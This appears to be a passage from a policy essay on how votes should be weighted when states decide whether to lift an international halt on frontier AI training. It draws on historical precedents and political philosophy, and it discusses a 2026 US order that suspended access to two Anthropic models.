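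The effect could be greater after a halt began. Some companies would sell the chips they had bought for training runs. If those chips were not all needed to run existing models, prices would fall just when governments had a reason to collect chips. The security motive would also weaken if the halt worked, because states would have less to fear from rivals' training runs. Votes could then account for a larger share of the remaining demand.

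How much a government would pay for votes depends on what it expects them to decide. A veto over lifting an AI halt might be worth tens of billions of dollars to a state that believed its rival would otherwise gain a permanent lead. A slightly larger share that changed no outcome would be worth almost nothing, as C's purchases show. A government might still want the larger share for prestige, which may be why Iran raised its stated oil reserves in 2010 just after Iraq did. But that cost Iran nothing, and governments seek prestige less when they have to pay for it.

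The stockpiling argument therefore gives little reason to expect that every member would hoard chips, but more reason to worry that one or two states close to having a veto would, and that their rivals would respond. Drafters can use the arithmetic above to identify the states close to a veto in advance.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to count chips as of a date that has already passed, so that later purchases would earn no votes. The Washington negotiators came close to this by starting from existing ships, and the Kigali Amendment did it fully when it set the baseline for rich countries.

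Basing votes on compute held at a past date has two main faults. First, the parties have to agree on the date. China's recorded share of compute has fallen since 2022, so Beijing would prefer an earlier date and Washington a later one. Second, the weights become outdated, as IMF quotas have. A state that grew quickly would eventually be able to break the halt but have too few votes to want to keep it. Promising to recount in five years would only postpone the race to acquire chips, as the trade journal's warning about cruisers shows.

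Averaging over several years reduces the votes gained from a last-minute purchase. With a three-year average, a unit that B buys in the final year counts as a third of a unit. But B needs only a tiny increase to pass 15 per cent, so even a third of a unit would give it a veto. Averaging therefore works better against large, sudden changes than against a state just below the threshold. It also favours states that are growing slowly. If B's holdings doubled each year, from 15 to 30 to 60, while the others' grew by half, B would have 24 per cent of the compute in the third year but about 21 per cent of the votes. Averaging also helps little if everyone knows in advance which years will count, as the Chinese refrigerant makers show.

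Square-root weights and caps give the largest state less reason to buy chips, but they increase the reward for smaller states. The table shows how many units each state in the five-state example would have to add to gain its own veto if the others added none.

| Rule | B | C | D or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional votes, 85 per cent required | Any increase | 13 | 14 |
| Square-root votes, 85 per cent required | Has one already | 4 | 5 |
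| Cap of 40 per cent, 85 per cent required | Has one already | 3 | 4 |
| Proportional votes, 80 per cent required | 6 | 20 | 21 |

Under square-root weights, C could gain a veto by doubling its 4 units, whereas with proportional votes it would have to more than quadruple them. With the cap, C would need even fewer added units. The cap also prevents A from countering C by adding units of its own, because even a thousand more would not reduce B's or C's share.

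A simpler fix may be to choose a required majority that leaves no state just short of a veto. At 80 per cent, as in the last row, B would have to raise its holdings by more than 40 per cent to gain a veto. This needs no new records, but it works only until the holdings change, and it would give C, D and E more influence than A or B might accept.

A treaty could also count only chips that a state has declared and that inspectors monitor. This would not stop purchases, but it would bring new chips under inspection. Suppose B has 15 declared units and 3 hidden ones. It gains a veto if it declares one hidden unit. If A has 6 hidden units, it can declare them to take the veto away, and B may then declare another. The two states would be competing to reveal chips, which would help a halt far more than competing to buy them, because inspectors cannot check a training limit on machines they do not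 know about.

Once B has a secure veto, it gains little by declaring its remaining chips. The rule would mostly uncover chips that companies had smuggled for ordinary business, not secret clusters for forbidden training. States could also keep chips undeclared until a close vote was approaching. Requiring a year of monitoring before a chip counted would prevent that, but it would delay the reward for honest declarations.

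Combining the two strongest remedies would reward disclosure without rewarding purchases. A declared and monitored chip would earn votes only if it was made before a past reference date, which the maker's records and the serial number could establish. B could still gain votes by revealing an old smuggled chip, but not by buying a new one. The treaty would have to let states replace worn-out chips with new ones of the same total capacity, much as the Washington treaty let navies replace old battleships up to a fixed tonnage. A state with few chips on the reference date would remain weak in the vote however many it added later, so C, D and E would have good reason to reject the rule unless the treaty protected them in some other way.

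## Compute-rich states as judges in their own cause

Even if no government bought chips for votes, compute-weighted voting would give the most say over lifting a halt to the states with the most to gain from lifting it. Critics can put the objection as an argument in four steps:

1. Nobody should judge their own cause.
2. A halt restrains mainly the states with the most compute.
3. Those states' companies and armed forces would gain most from resuming.
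4. Therefore those states' votes should not decide when training resumes.

Lawyers call the principle that nobody may judge his own cause *nemo iudex in sua causa*. The English judge Edward Coke relied on it in 1610 against London's College of Physicians, which could punish unlicensed doctors and keep part of the fines. James Madison later extended it to legislatures, and wrote that a man may not judge his own cause "because his interest would certainly bias his judgment".

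Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the principle that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. Legislators in many American states draw their own districts and set their own salaries, and federal judges rule on laws about judges' pay. Vermeule argues that anyone who invokes the principle must also show that the conflict of interest is avoidable and that avoiding it would do more good than harm.

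The principle also fits judging better than voting. Citizens can vote on taxes they will pay because an election is partly a way of adding up interests. A vote to lift a halt involves both judging facts and adding up interests. Whether developers can keep a new model under control is a question of fact, and an interested state's answer deserves less trust. How much risk to accept in return for new medicines is a matter of preference, so a state's interest in the outcome is a reason to give it a say. The principle is therefore a stronger objection to letting A and B decide whether the safety conditions have been met than to giving them any vote at all.

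### How large the interest is

A halt would mainly restrain the United States and China if the training limit were near the frontier. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, it would also restrain dozens of other governments and many companies. At either level, it would hold back states that hoped to catch up later.

A great deal of money is at stake. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but most of the growth is for AI. Google's quarterly cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

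Meta raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion in October, to $825 billion. Companies with commitments like these would want to use what they have paid for. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that AI infrastructure worth over $3.5 trillion could lose value by 2030 if revenue disappoints. A long halt would make such a loss more likely.

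Compute-rich states have a large interest in the decision, but it does not always favour resumption, because some companies might gain from a halt. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter. If governments allowed existing models to keep running, the company with the best model could stop paying to develop the next one, and no rival could legally overtake it. Its government might then want to prolong the halt.

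The military interest is harder to measure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Governments rarely publish how much such an advantage would be worth to them.

American official statements firmly favour speed. In September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had asked the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He made a similar case to Asia-Pacific leaders in November, crediting AI with "extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*.

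The laboratory leaders' appeals are evidence to the contrary, since a slower pace would lose their companies business. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence and urging AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

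These appeals should not count for too much, because companies kept increasing their spending while their leaders called for restraint, and Amodei still opposes a halt. Trump and his allies have also called the leaders' concerns overblown or self-serving. The second charge is a conflict-of-interest argument against those who want restraint, since rules that slow everyone can protect whoever is ahead. But the appeals show that a government can want speed more than the companies it hosts do. Since governments would cast the votes, excluding company lobbyists from the talks would not remove the conflict of interest.

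### The abstention rule that members stopped applying

The League of Nations had to decide whether parties to a dispute could vote on it in 1925, when Britain and Turkey both claimed Mosul, now in northern Iraq. The League's court advised that the Council's decision had to be unanimous but that the two parties' votes would not count, citing the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit". The Spectator (1925) reported that when the Council voted to adopt this advice, the British representative did not vote, while Turkey's "ostentatiously" did, but the Council did not count his vote. The Council then gave Mosul to Iraq, which Britain controlled, and Turkey accepted the loss the following year.

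A commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, objects that the court took its rule from a clause about recommendations and applied it to a binding decision. The UN Charter treats the two differently. Under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute must abstain from Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of that dispute, even if it is a permanent member. The rule does not apply to votes on sanctions or the use of force, so the great powers accepted it only where losing would harm them least.

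Members at first followed the rule against voting on their own disputes. Security Council Report (2026), a non-profit that follows the Council's work, cites eight cases between 1946 and 1951. India and Pakistan each abstained on their own dispute while they sat on the Council. But one scholar found 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990. Argentina was the last member to cite the rule when declining to vote, in June 1960, after Israeli agents took the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

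Members could easily avoid the abstention rule because the Charter does not define a "dispute" or a "party" to one, and a government can claim that a matter is only a "situation". The rule also depends on someone raising it before the vote. No Council member raised it in 2014 when Russia vetoed a resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members may have feared questions about their own votes. Its *In Hindsight* (2014) concluded that the rule seemed to have vanished "under a tacit agreement".

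Some governments have tried to revive the rule in Article 27(3). Ukraine, then an elected member of the Council, complained in 2016 that the rule "continues to be blatantly ignored" (Sievers and Daws 2017, *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*). In November 2025 nine non-members, some speaking for larger groups, asked the Council to follow it, but no Council member joined them. Security Council Report suggests that the General Assembly could define the rule's terms or ask the International Court of Justice to define them.

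Drafters of a halt could avoid the vagueness by defining an interested state with a measurable test, such as whether its developers have trained a model above the training limit. No member would then have to accuse another before a vote. But a clearer definition would not make a powerful state obey a rule it had come to dislike.

### Whaling states and their opponents

The International Whaling Commission has never barred interested members from voting. The 1982 ban on commercial whaling passed by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, one vote more than the three-quarters it needed. The members promised to keep the ban under review based on the best scientific advice. In 1994 they accepted their scientists' method for calculating safe catches, but they have never used it to set commercial limits.

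Most of the states that want to keep the whaling ban have no whaling industry, so they lose little by it, and opposing whaling is popular with their voters. Defenders of the ban argue that whaling countries often broke earlier limits, so a catch that is safe on paper might not be safe at sea. They may be right, but the case still shows that members without a commercial stake can keep a restriction for reasons other than the evidence.

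Both sides also recruited allies. Japan has denied buying votes with its aid, but a press release from opponents of whaling, carried by Scoop, quotes the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda as saying that his country's support was partly a "quid pro quo" for Japanese assistance, provided the whales were not endangered. Australia used ordinary diplomacy, sending its environment minister to the Marshall Islands before one annual meeting to win support against whaling, as The Scientist reported.

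In 2010 undercover reporters from The Sunday Times posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted votes *against* whaling. They filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating for bribes (Jamaica Observer, *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet*, 2010). The sting suggests that some votes were for sale to either side, so excluding the whaling states would not have made the electorate impartial.

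The whaling states could also exempt themselves from the ban. Several filed formal objections within months of the vote, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, and the ban does not bind a member whose objection stands. Norway resumed commercial whaling under its objection in 1993.

### Approval by disinterested shareholders

Company law has a more developed answer to this conflict of interest. A controlling shareholder who wants to buy out the other owners could use its own votes to approve a low price. In 2014 the highest court of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, held that judges would generally not second-guess such a buyout if the controller had made it conditional from the start on approval by both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the shares held by the other owners.

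The controller can still abandon the deal, so it can refuse a decision but no longer impose one. This arrangement suits a halt better than abstention does, because a state in A's position could refuse to end the halt but would need other members' consent to end it.

However, copying the rule exactly would disappoint the states without compute. Shareholders vote by shares, so states would vote by compute. Without A's 75 units, 25 remain, and B holds 15 of them. B's consent would then be necessary and sufficient, which would make the rule a dual key. C, D and E would have a say only if B also counted as interested. Any two of them would then hold a majority of the remaining 10 units.

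Rules requiring independent approval of deals with a controlling shareholder have also come under pressure from the people they restrain. In 2025, after several companies had left Delaware or threatened to leave, its legislature made approval by either independent directors or the other shareholders sufficient for most such deals, although buyouts still need both. Britain dropped the compulsory vote on large deals between listed companies and their main shareholders in 2024, partly to attract companies to its stock market. Delaware and Britain have courts that can enforce such rules. If companies can still weaken them by threatening to leave, a state that can abandon a treaty has even more leverage.

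### Three replies

Defenders of giving the compute-rich a decisive vote can reply that a decision the powerful do not accept will not hold. Norway's objection and Japan's departure support this reply. But a state can accept a result without casting the deciding vote, as Turkey did over Mosul, though Turkey was the weaker party. How much A would tolerate depends on which way it loses. If other states lift the halt against its wishes, it faces B's training runs. If they keep the halt, A loses time and money, but so does B. A will probably insist on protection against a lift it opposes and may accept some risk that the halt continues against its wishes.

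Another reply is that states without compute have interests too. They may want cheap access to models, payment for their votes or a longer halt in which to catch up. Some already depend on American decisions. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before supplying advanced chips to certain customers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. A Malaysian delegate voting on a halt would have that requirement in mind.

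American courts have a rule for cases in which every available judge has the same conflict. Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity* that "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". This weakens the case for barring A and B from voting, but it does not justify giving them more votes than everyone else. The conflicts also differ because A's comes from what it already owns, while C's comes largely from what others might offer it. A treaty can restrict offers more easily than it can change who owns the chips.

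Compute-rich states would suffer from a catastrophe too, but this does not make their votes neutral, because they may also gain more from resuming. Suppose that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for every state, and that safe resumption would be worth 20 to compute-rich A and 1 to compute-poor C. Resuming is worthwhile for A if the chance of catastrophe is below about 17 per cent, but for C only if it is below about 1 per cent. Even if both agreed that the risk was 5 per cent, A would vote to resume and C would vote against. The argument from shared risk is most persuasive when experts think the danger is either very large or negligible, because A and C would then vote the same way.

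### Comparing the remedies

In the five-state example, suppose that A and B count as interested. The table shows how many of C, D and E must support lifting the halt for it to end. Unless otherwise noted, each state has one vote and lifting the halt requires more votes for than against.

| Rule | A and B both want to resume | Only A does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
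| A and B abstain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A must agree, with a majority of the other states' compute | 0 | Cannot end | Cannot end |
| A and B may vote only to keep the halt | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with votes proportional to compute | 2 | Cannot end | Cannot end |

The main fault of abstention is that it gives no weight to what A and B want. Two small states could end the halt even if neither A nor B wanted to resume, and A and B would then each have to guess whether the other would start training.

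Letting interested states vote only to keep the halt fits the objection better, because the objection concerns their interest in resuming. A's and B's votes to lift the halt would not count, so they could not lift it by themselves, but each could make lifting it harder. With votes proportional to compute, either could block lifting alone, because A's 75 votes or B's 15 outweigh the 10 held by C, D and E together. The result is the same as requiring separate majorities of states with compute and states without.

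The rule still does not address a state's interest in prolonging the halt. If A's companies had the best existing models, A could vote to prolong the halt for profit, and its vote would count in full. B could also vote to prolong it, to stop A from moving further ahead. If the halt lapsed unless members renewed it, drafters would also have to reverse the rule and count interested states' votes only in favour of renewal.

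A narrower remedy would bar A and B from judging the facts but let them vote on the response. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits exclusion in a similar way. When one member requests a short-notice inspection of another, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, and neither state may take part in that decision. No government is known to have requested such an inspection, so the exclusion remains untested.

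A halt treaty could let members other than A and B appoint the experts who decide whether a model has passed the agreed safety tests. A and B would supply evidence and answer questions, since their developers know the models best. If the experts found that the model had passed, all five states would vote on whether to resume, under whatever rule they had chosen. A could refuse to resume after a favourable finding, but it could not use its votes to resume after an unfavourable one.

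## Whether votes should follow capability or exposure to the risk

Limiting the votes of interested states leaves open how many votes the others should have. Compute-weighted voting gives the most say to the states that could break or enforce the halt. A rival view is that the people who would suffer if resumption went wrong should have the most say, however few chips their country has.

### Votes for everyone with something at stake

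The rival view is the affected-interests principle. The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Defenders often cite women before they had the vote, since parliaments passed laws that shaped their lives without giving them a say. Another common example is a state that builds a nuclear power station just inside its border, where an accident could harm people in the neighbouring country.

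The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, found that the principle of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and that depends on who the voters are. If only A and B vote, and they keep the halt, no new model reaches E, so E seems to have had no claim to vote. But if E had voted, the result might have been different. Goodin's solution is to give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which for most decisions means nearly everyone in the world.

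*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but concludes that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of setting boundaries between electorates. That is a serious problem for decisions about bus routes, but it matters much less for lifting an AI halt, where a reasonable person might already have said that everyone had something at stake.

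Goodin's reading covers who should vote but not how much each vote should count. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power should be proportional to people's stakes. A person's stake is how much difference the decision would make to their life, so strong feelings do not count, and money counts only as far as it helps people live well. Equal votes suit a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it. The rule also explains why a town decides its own affairs without asking the rest of the country.

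They support the proposal with a short theorem. Suppose that members must choose between two options, x and y. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under x, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off. Each person's vote then has the weight:

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If votes are weighted by how much each voter stands to gain or lose, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, x beats y exactly when the people who prefer x would gain more in total from it than the people who prefer y would lose. This weighting also prevents cycles, in which one majority prefers x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x.

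Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people often know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person prefers, so a vote can still be needed even when stakes can be measured well enough to weight votes by them.

The theorem requires new weights for every pair of options. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, likewise argue that the weight of a vote should depend only on how much each decision affects the voter. A treaty with fixed weights cannot meet this condition, because a state might have a great deal at stake in a general resumption and almost nothing in an exemption for one medical model.

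### Why a stake might not earn a vote

In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), the Oxford philosopher David Miller doubts that having interests at stake in a decision gives anyone a right to vote on it. Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, but they do not sit on the selection committee. When firms bid for a government contract, their employees do not help choose the winner. In Miller's view, people can usually demand that decision-makers give their interests due consideration, which sometimes includes a chance to speak and, more rarely, a vote.

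Applied to a halt, these examples count mostly against A and B, whose companies resemble the bidders. The examples are also persuasive only because someone impartial makes the choice in them. If A and B were the whole committee, C, D and E would have little reason to trust it to consider their interests.

Miller finds a competing rule, the all-subjected principle, more plausible in many cases. It holds that people should have a say if a body's decisions can bind them, because being bound exposes them to domination. The rule works well for starting a halt, which binds developers in every member state, but badly for lifting one, which may endanger everyone without binding anyone.

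Someone also has to decide who gets a vote. If that decision needs a democratic vote, someone has to decide who votes on it, and so on without end. In a treaty, negotiators settle the question, so the states that write the first draft have more influence over who gets a vote than any theory does.

Miller himself proposes choosing electorates likely to promote political equality and solidarity among their members. A single world electorate would have little of either, which is a good reason to let governments vote on a halt instead of holding a global referendum. But this reason does not determine how many votes each government should have.

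The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say, because unequal votes make some people superior to others. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that unequal votes need not create a hierarchy when stakes are unequal. This reply is more convincing for weights that change with each decision than for compute weights, which would give the same state the most votes every time.

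### The case for capability

The case for giving capable states more votes rests partly on cost, enforcement and willingness to join. The comparison with the IMF showed that compute is a poor measure of cost and enforcement, and that willingness to join more easily justifies giving these states a veto than a majority of the votes.

Another argument for weighted votes is responsibility. The companies that would train dangerous models are mostly American and Chinese, and their governments would have to control them and answer for any harm. Those governments can reasonably ask for the authority to carry out these duties, but they already have it at home, where they can be stricter than the treaty without anyone's consent. Their duties don't entitle them to extra votes on how much risk other countries must accept, just as a factory owner who is liable for pollution doesn't get extra votes on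 how much pollution the town should allow.

Capable states may also know more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people several votes, because expertise doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should gain influence by persuading voters. In a footnote, though, they say extra votes for the better informed may be acceptable when people all want the same thing and they differ only in what they know.

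The threat of extinction gives every country a nearly equal stake, which strengthens the argument for weighting votes by knowledge. Compute, however, is a poor guide to knowledge. Britain owns few chips, but its AI Security Institute tests the leading models, while a Gulf state could host hundreds of thousands of chips without learning much about the models that run on them.

The ability to break the halt is harder to fit into any theory of fair votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count threats as an illegitimate source of influence and would ideally adjust formal power to account for them, so on their view A's ability to walk out and start training is a reason to give it fewer votes. They admit that nobody could make such adjustments in practice, and A would be unlikely to sign a treaty that included them. Drafters may have to give A a veto to get its signature, but A's ability to break the halt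 does not entitle it to one.

Large states have accepted equal votes when they could easily leave. Forethought notes that Western powers would not back a planned International Trade Organization in the 1940s without votes weighted in their favour, but joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with equal votes because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. A halt must be hard to leave, so A has more reason to insist on weighted votes.

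### How far the results diverge

Suppose that state A has 300 million people, B and E have 1 billion each, C has 10 million and D has 190 million. If lifting the halt risks killing everyone, each person's life is equally at stake, which is a reason to give states votes in proportion to population. One vote per state would give a citizen of C a hundred times the voting weight of a citizen of B.

If the danger is lost income, the stakes differ between countries. Suppose that resuming training would raise incomes by 1 per cent in A, B and C, and lower them by 1 per cent in D and 3 per cent in E, where many people do work that AI could replace. Average income is $80,000 in A, $12,000 in B, $50,000 in C, $10,000 in D and $2,000 in E. The stakes can be measured by adding up the dollars gained or lost. They can also be measured by counting each person's gain or loss as a proportion of their income,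 because $60 matters far more to someone who lives on $2,000 a year than to someone who lives on $80,000.

The table gives each state's percentage of the votes and the groups that could lift the halt by simple majority.

| Votes follow | A | B | C | D | E | Who can lift the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 75 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3 | A alone |
| One vote per state | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Any three |
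| Population | 12 | 40 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 40 | Any two of A, B and E |
| Square root of population | 17.8 | 32.4 | 3.2 | 14.1 | 32.4 | Any two of A, B and E |
| Income at stake, in dollars | 54.1 | 27.0 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 13.5 | A alone |
| Income at stake, as a proportion | 6.7 | 22.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 66.7 | E alone |

In both population rows, C and D are dummies, although they have 200 million people between them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this kind of result because power cannot be divided finely in a small body, and they apply their principle to voting weights rather than voting power. That defence is weaker for a treaty with fixed weights, under which C and D would have no influence on any vote.

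Using the square root of population changes the shares but not the result. *On the democratic weights of nations* (2017) finds that fair weights depend on how much people disagree within each country compared with how much countries differ from one another. Votes on a halt would probably divide countries from one another, which is a reason to keep the weights closer to plain population.

The last two rows use the same facts and reach opposite results. If every government votes for whichever outcome gives its people more income, A, B and C support lifting the halt. They win with 82 per cent of the vote when votes follow dollars, and lose with 29 per cent when votes follow proportions of income. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that stakes have to come from a theory of justice. They also note that old property qualifications for voting rested on a rough version of their principle, because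 people assumed that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. Governments that disagree about justice would therefore choose different weights, and each could argue that its own were fair.

Even a deadly risk would not always make stakes equal, because a stake is the net difference between the options. The previous section's example assumed that every state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that A would gain 20 and C would gain 1 from safe resumption. If the risk is 5 per cent, resuming is worth 14 to A and minus 4 to C, so A's stake is more than three times as large. If the risk is just under 17 per cent, A's expected gains and losses cancel out, so it would have almost no votes. The stakes converge only when the risk is very high. At 50 per cent, they are minus 40 for A and minus 50 for C.

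Members would therefore have to agree on the risk before they could divide the votes, although the risk is the main question in the vote. The reply that stakes are easier to know than preferences does not help here. A treaty could avoid the problem by treating everyone's stake as equal. This is roughly right when the risk is high, but when the risk is low it gives too much weight to the people who would gain least.

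Population could also be an extra condition, so that lifting the halt required the consent of A and B and of states with a majority of all people. This would change nothing in the example, because A and B have 52 per cent of the population. But the United States and China have only about 21 per cent of the world's people, so a real treaty with this rule would also need the support of states with almost another 30 per cent. MacAskill's plan gives population a much smaller role, using it to divide half of the 10 per cent of equity reserved for all countries in good standing.

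### Which rule could claim legitimacy

A rule can be somewhat unfair and still deserve obedience. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, set out a widely used standard for global bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought that consent by states was too weak a test, since weak states often have no real choice and many governments do not represent their people. They thought global democracy was out of reach. Their standard has these parts:

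- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not violate basic human rights.
- It does more good than any feasible alternative.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues its declared goals.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to check all this and to challenge its aims.

Capability matters to legitimacy because it affects which alternatives are feasible. If A would refuse every other rule, a halt with compute-weighted votes might be the best available, and so legitimate on this point. But A has a strong incentive to exaggerate how firmly it would refuse. Large states accept equal votes on the IAEA's Board, which is a weak reason to doubt A's claim.

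Exposure matters more for consent and information. MIRI's draft makes leaving so hard that staying would be weak evidence of a member's consent. It also lets the United States and China decide what other members may see. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, E could have a strong claim to the inspectors' reports and to a public explanation of any resumption, even if it had no vote.

There is little direct evidence on how weighted votes affect legitimacy. Forethought's survey lists lower compliance and a higher risk that strong states will exploit weak ones among the drawbacks of weighted voting, but it draws these from theory. The survey also describes a study in which about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations rated their own organisations. Delegates saw more legitimacy in regional bodies, bodies open to non-state groups, and bodies whose members deliberated. They thought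 organisations that decided by consensus were worse at solving problems. Forethought's summary of the study gives no result for weighted votes, and delegates' views may differ from those of the governments and citizens who have to comply.

Developing countries have long complained that they have too little say at the IMF, and that its loan conditions are too harsh as a result. In the 1960s and 1970s they campaigned against weighted voting generally, and in 1964 they obtained a new UN trade forum in which countries negotiated as blocs. But few have left the IMF, because they may need its loans. They have won modest changes there, including a third seat for sub-Saharan Africa on its board in 2024.

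Some states have also built alternative institutions. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which weights votes largely by members' capital and gives China enough votes to block major decisions. Beijing evidently objects less to weighted voting than to its own share of the votes at the IMF. Development banks can operate alongside each other, but an AI halt would end if a second authority allowed training.

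### Who takes part in governing AI

Few states have much practice making decisions about AI together. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few take part continuously in the most important international efforts. In 2024, the UN advisory body whose report Natorski discusses compared seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

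The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, shows the same pattern. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich, and none came from Africa or from South or South-East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

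The UN General Assembly tried to widen participation in August 2025 by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every state can speak. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two voted against, including the United States.

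The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group with a co-leader from Cambridge, recommends putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. Such a system would also benefit Beijing because Washington would be easy to outvote. The panel could still be useful in a halt by helping to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus on safety, but the American vote suggests that Washington would not accept its judgement as binding.

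### One capital decides

In June 2026 the US government decided on its own whether people in other countries could use two of the most capable AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreigners, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department relied on national security export controls, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

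This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

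About two weeks later, some 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said the controls were lifted because the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

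The suspension affected far more people than could have voted on it. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that another government took part in either decision. The second is the closer parallel to lifting a halt. If the models were as dangerous as the department feared, the possible victims included foreign banks and hospitals, whose governments had no say in whether the remedy was good enough.

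A single government could also act within hours, which a council of states would have found difficult, and people in other countries would have benefited if the flaw had been serious. The case is also a limited test because the order concerned access to two finished models, customers could still use Anthropic's others, and nobody had to stop training.

One letter to a company in California cut off users in every country, regardless of where the chips serving them were located, which shows where control lies. A rule that counted compute by location would have credited some of those chips to the countries hosting them.

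The suspension failed part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard because outsiders could not read the order or check the reasons for ending it. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### What states without a vote can still do

States without votes on lifting a halt would still have ways to influence it. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that middle powers like Australia cannot enforce a pause but can draft rules and bring rivals together. The rules it means, such as human control over lethal force, are ones each side would want to follow whatever its rival did. A halt is different, as the essay says, because each side has to trust the other to stop. Drafting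 would therefore help a halt less than it would help those rules.

Refusing inspections is the simplest form of pressure. If E kept inspectors out, A and B could not be sure that nobody was hiding chips there, which would give E some leverage if it wanted money, access to models or a seat on the council. But refusing is useless to a state that fears an early resumption, because it weakens the halt that the state wants to keep.

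**Control over data centres** helps a little more, because a host could deny power or permits to any training run it thought premature. In the example where A's companies keep 10 of their 75 units in D and E, A would still have 65 units at home if both hosts refused, more than four times B's total. A host that wanted the halt lifted could instead offer its sites to developers who ignored the halt, though other members would probably cut off its supply of new chips.

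Withholding the inputs for chips is the strongest option for a cautious state. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could agree not to supply any country that resumed training without wider consent. The sanction would take effect slowly, because existing chips would keep working. The suppliers are also vulnerable to American pressure, since ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego and Taiwan depends on American military support.

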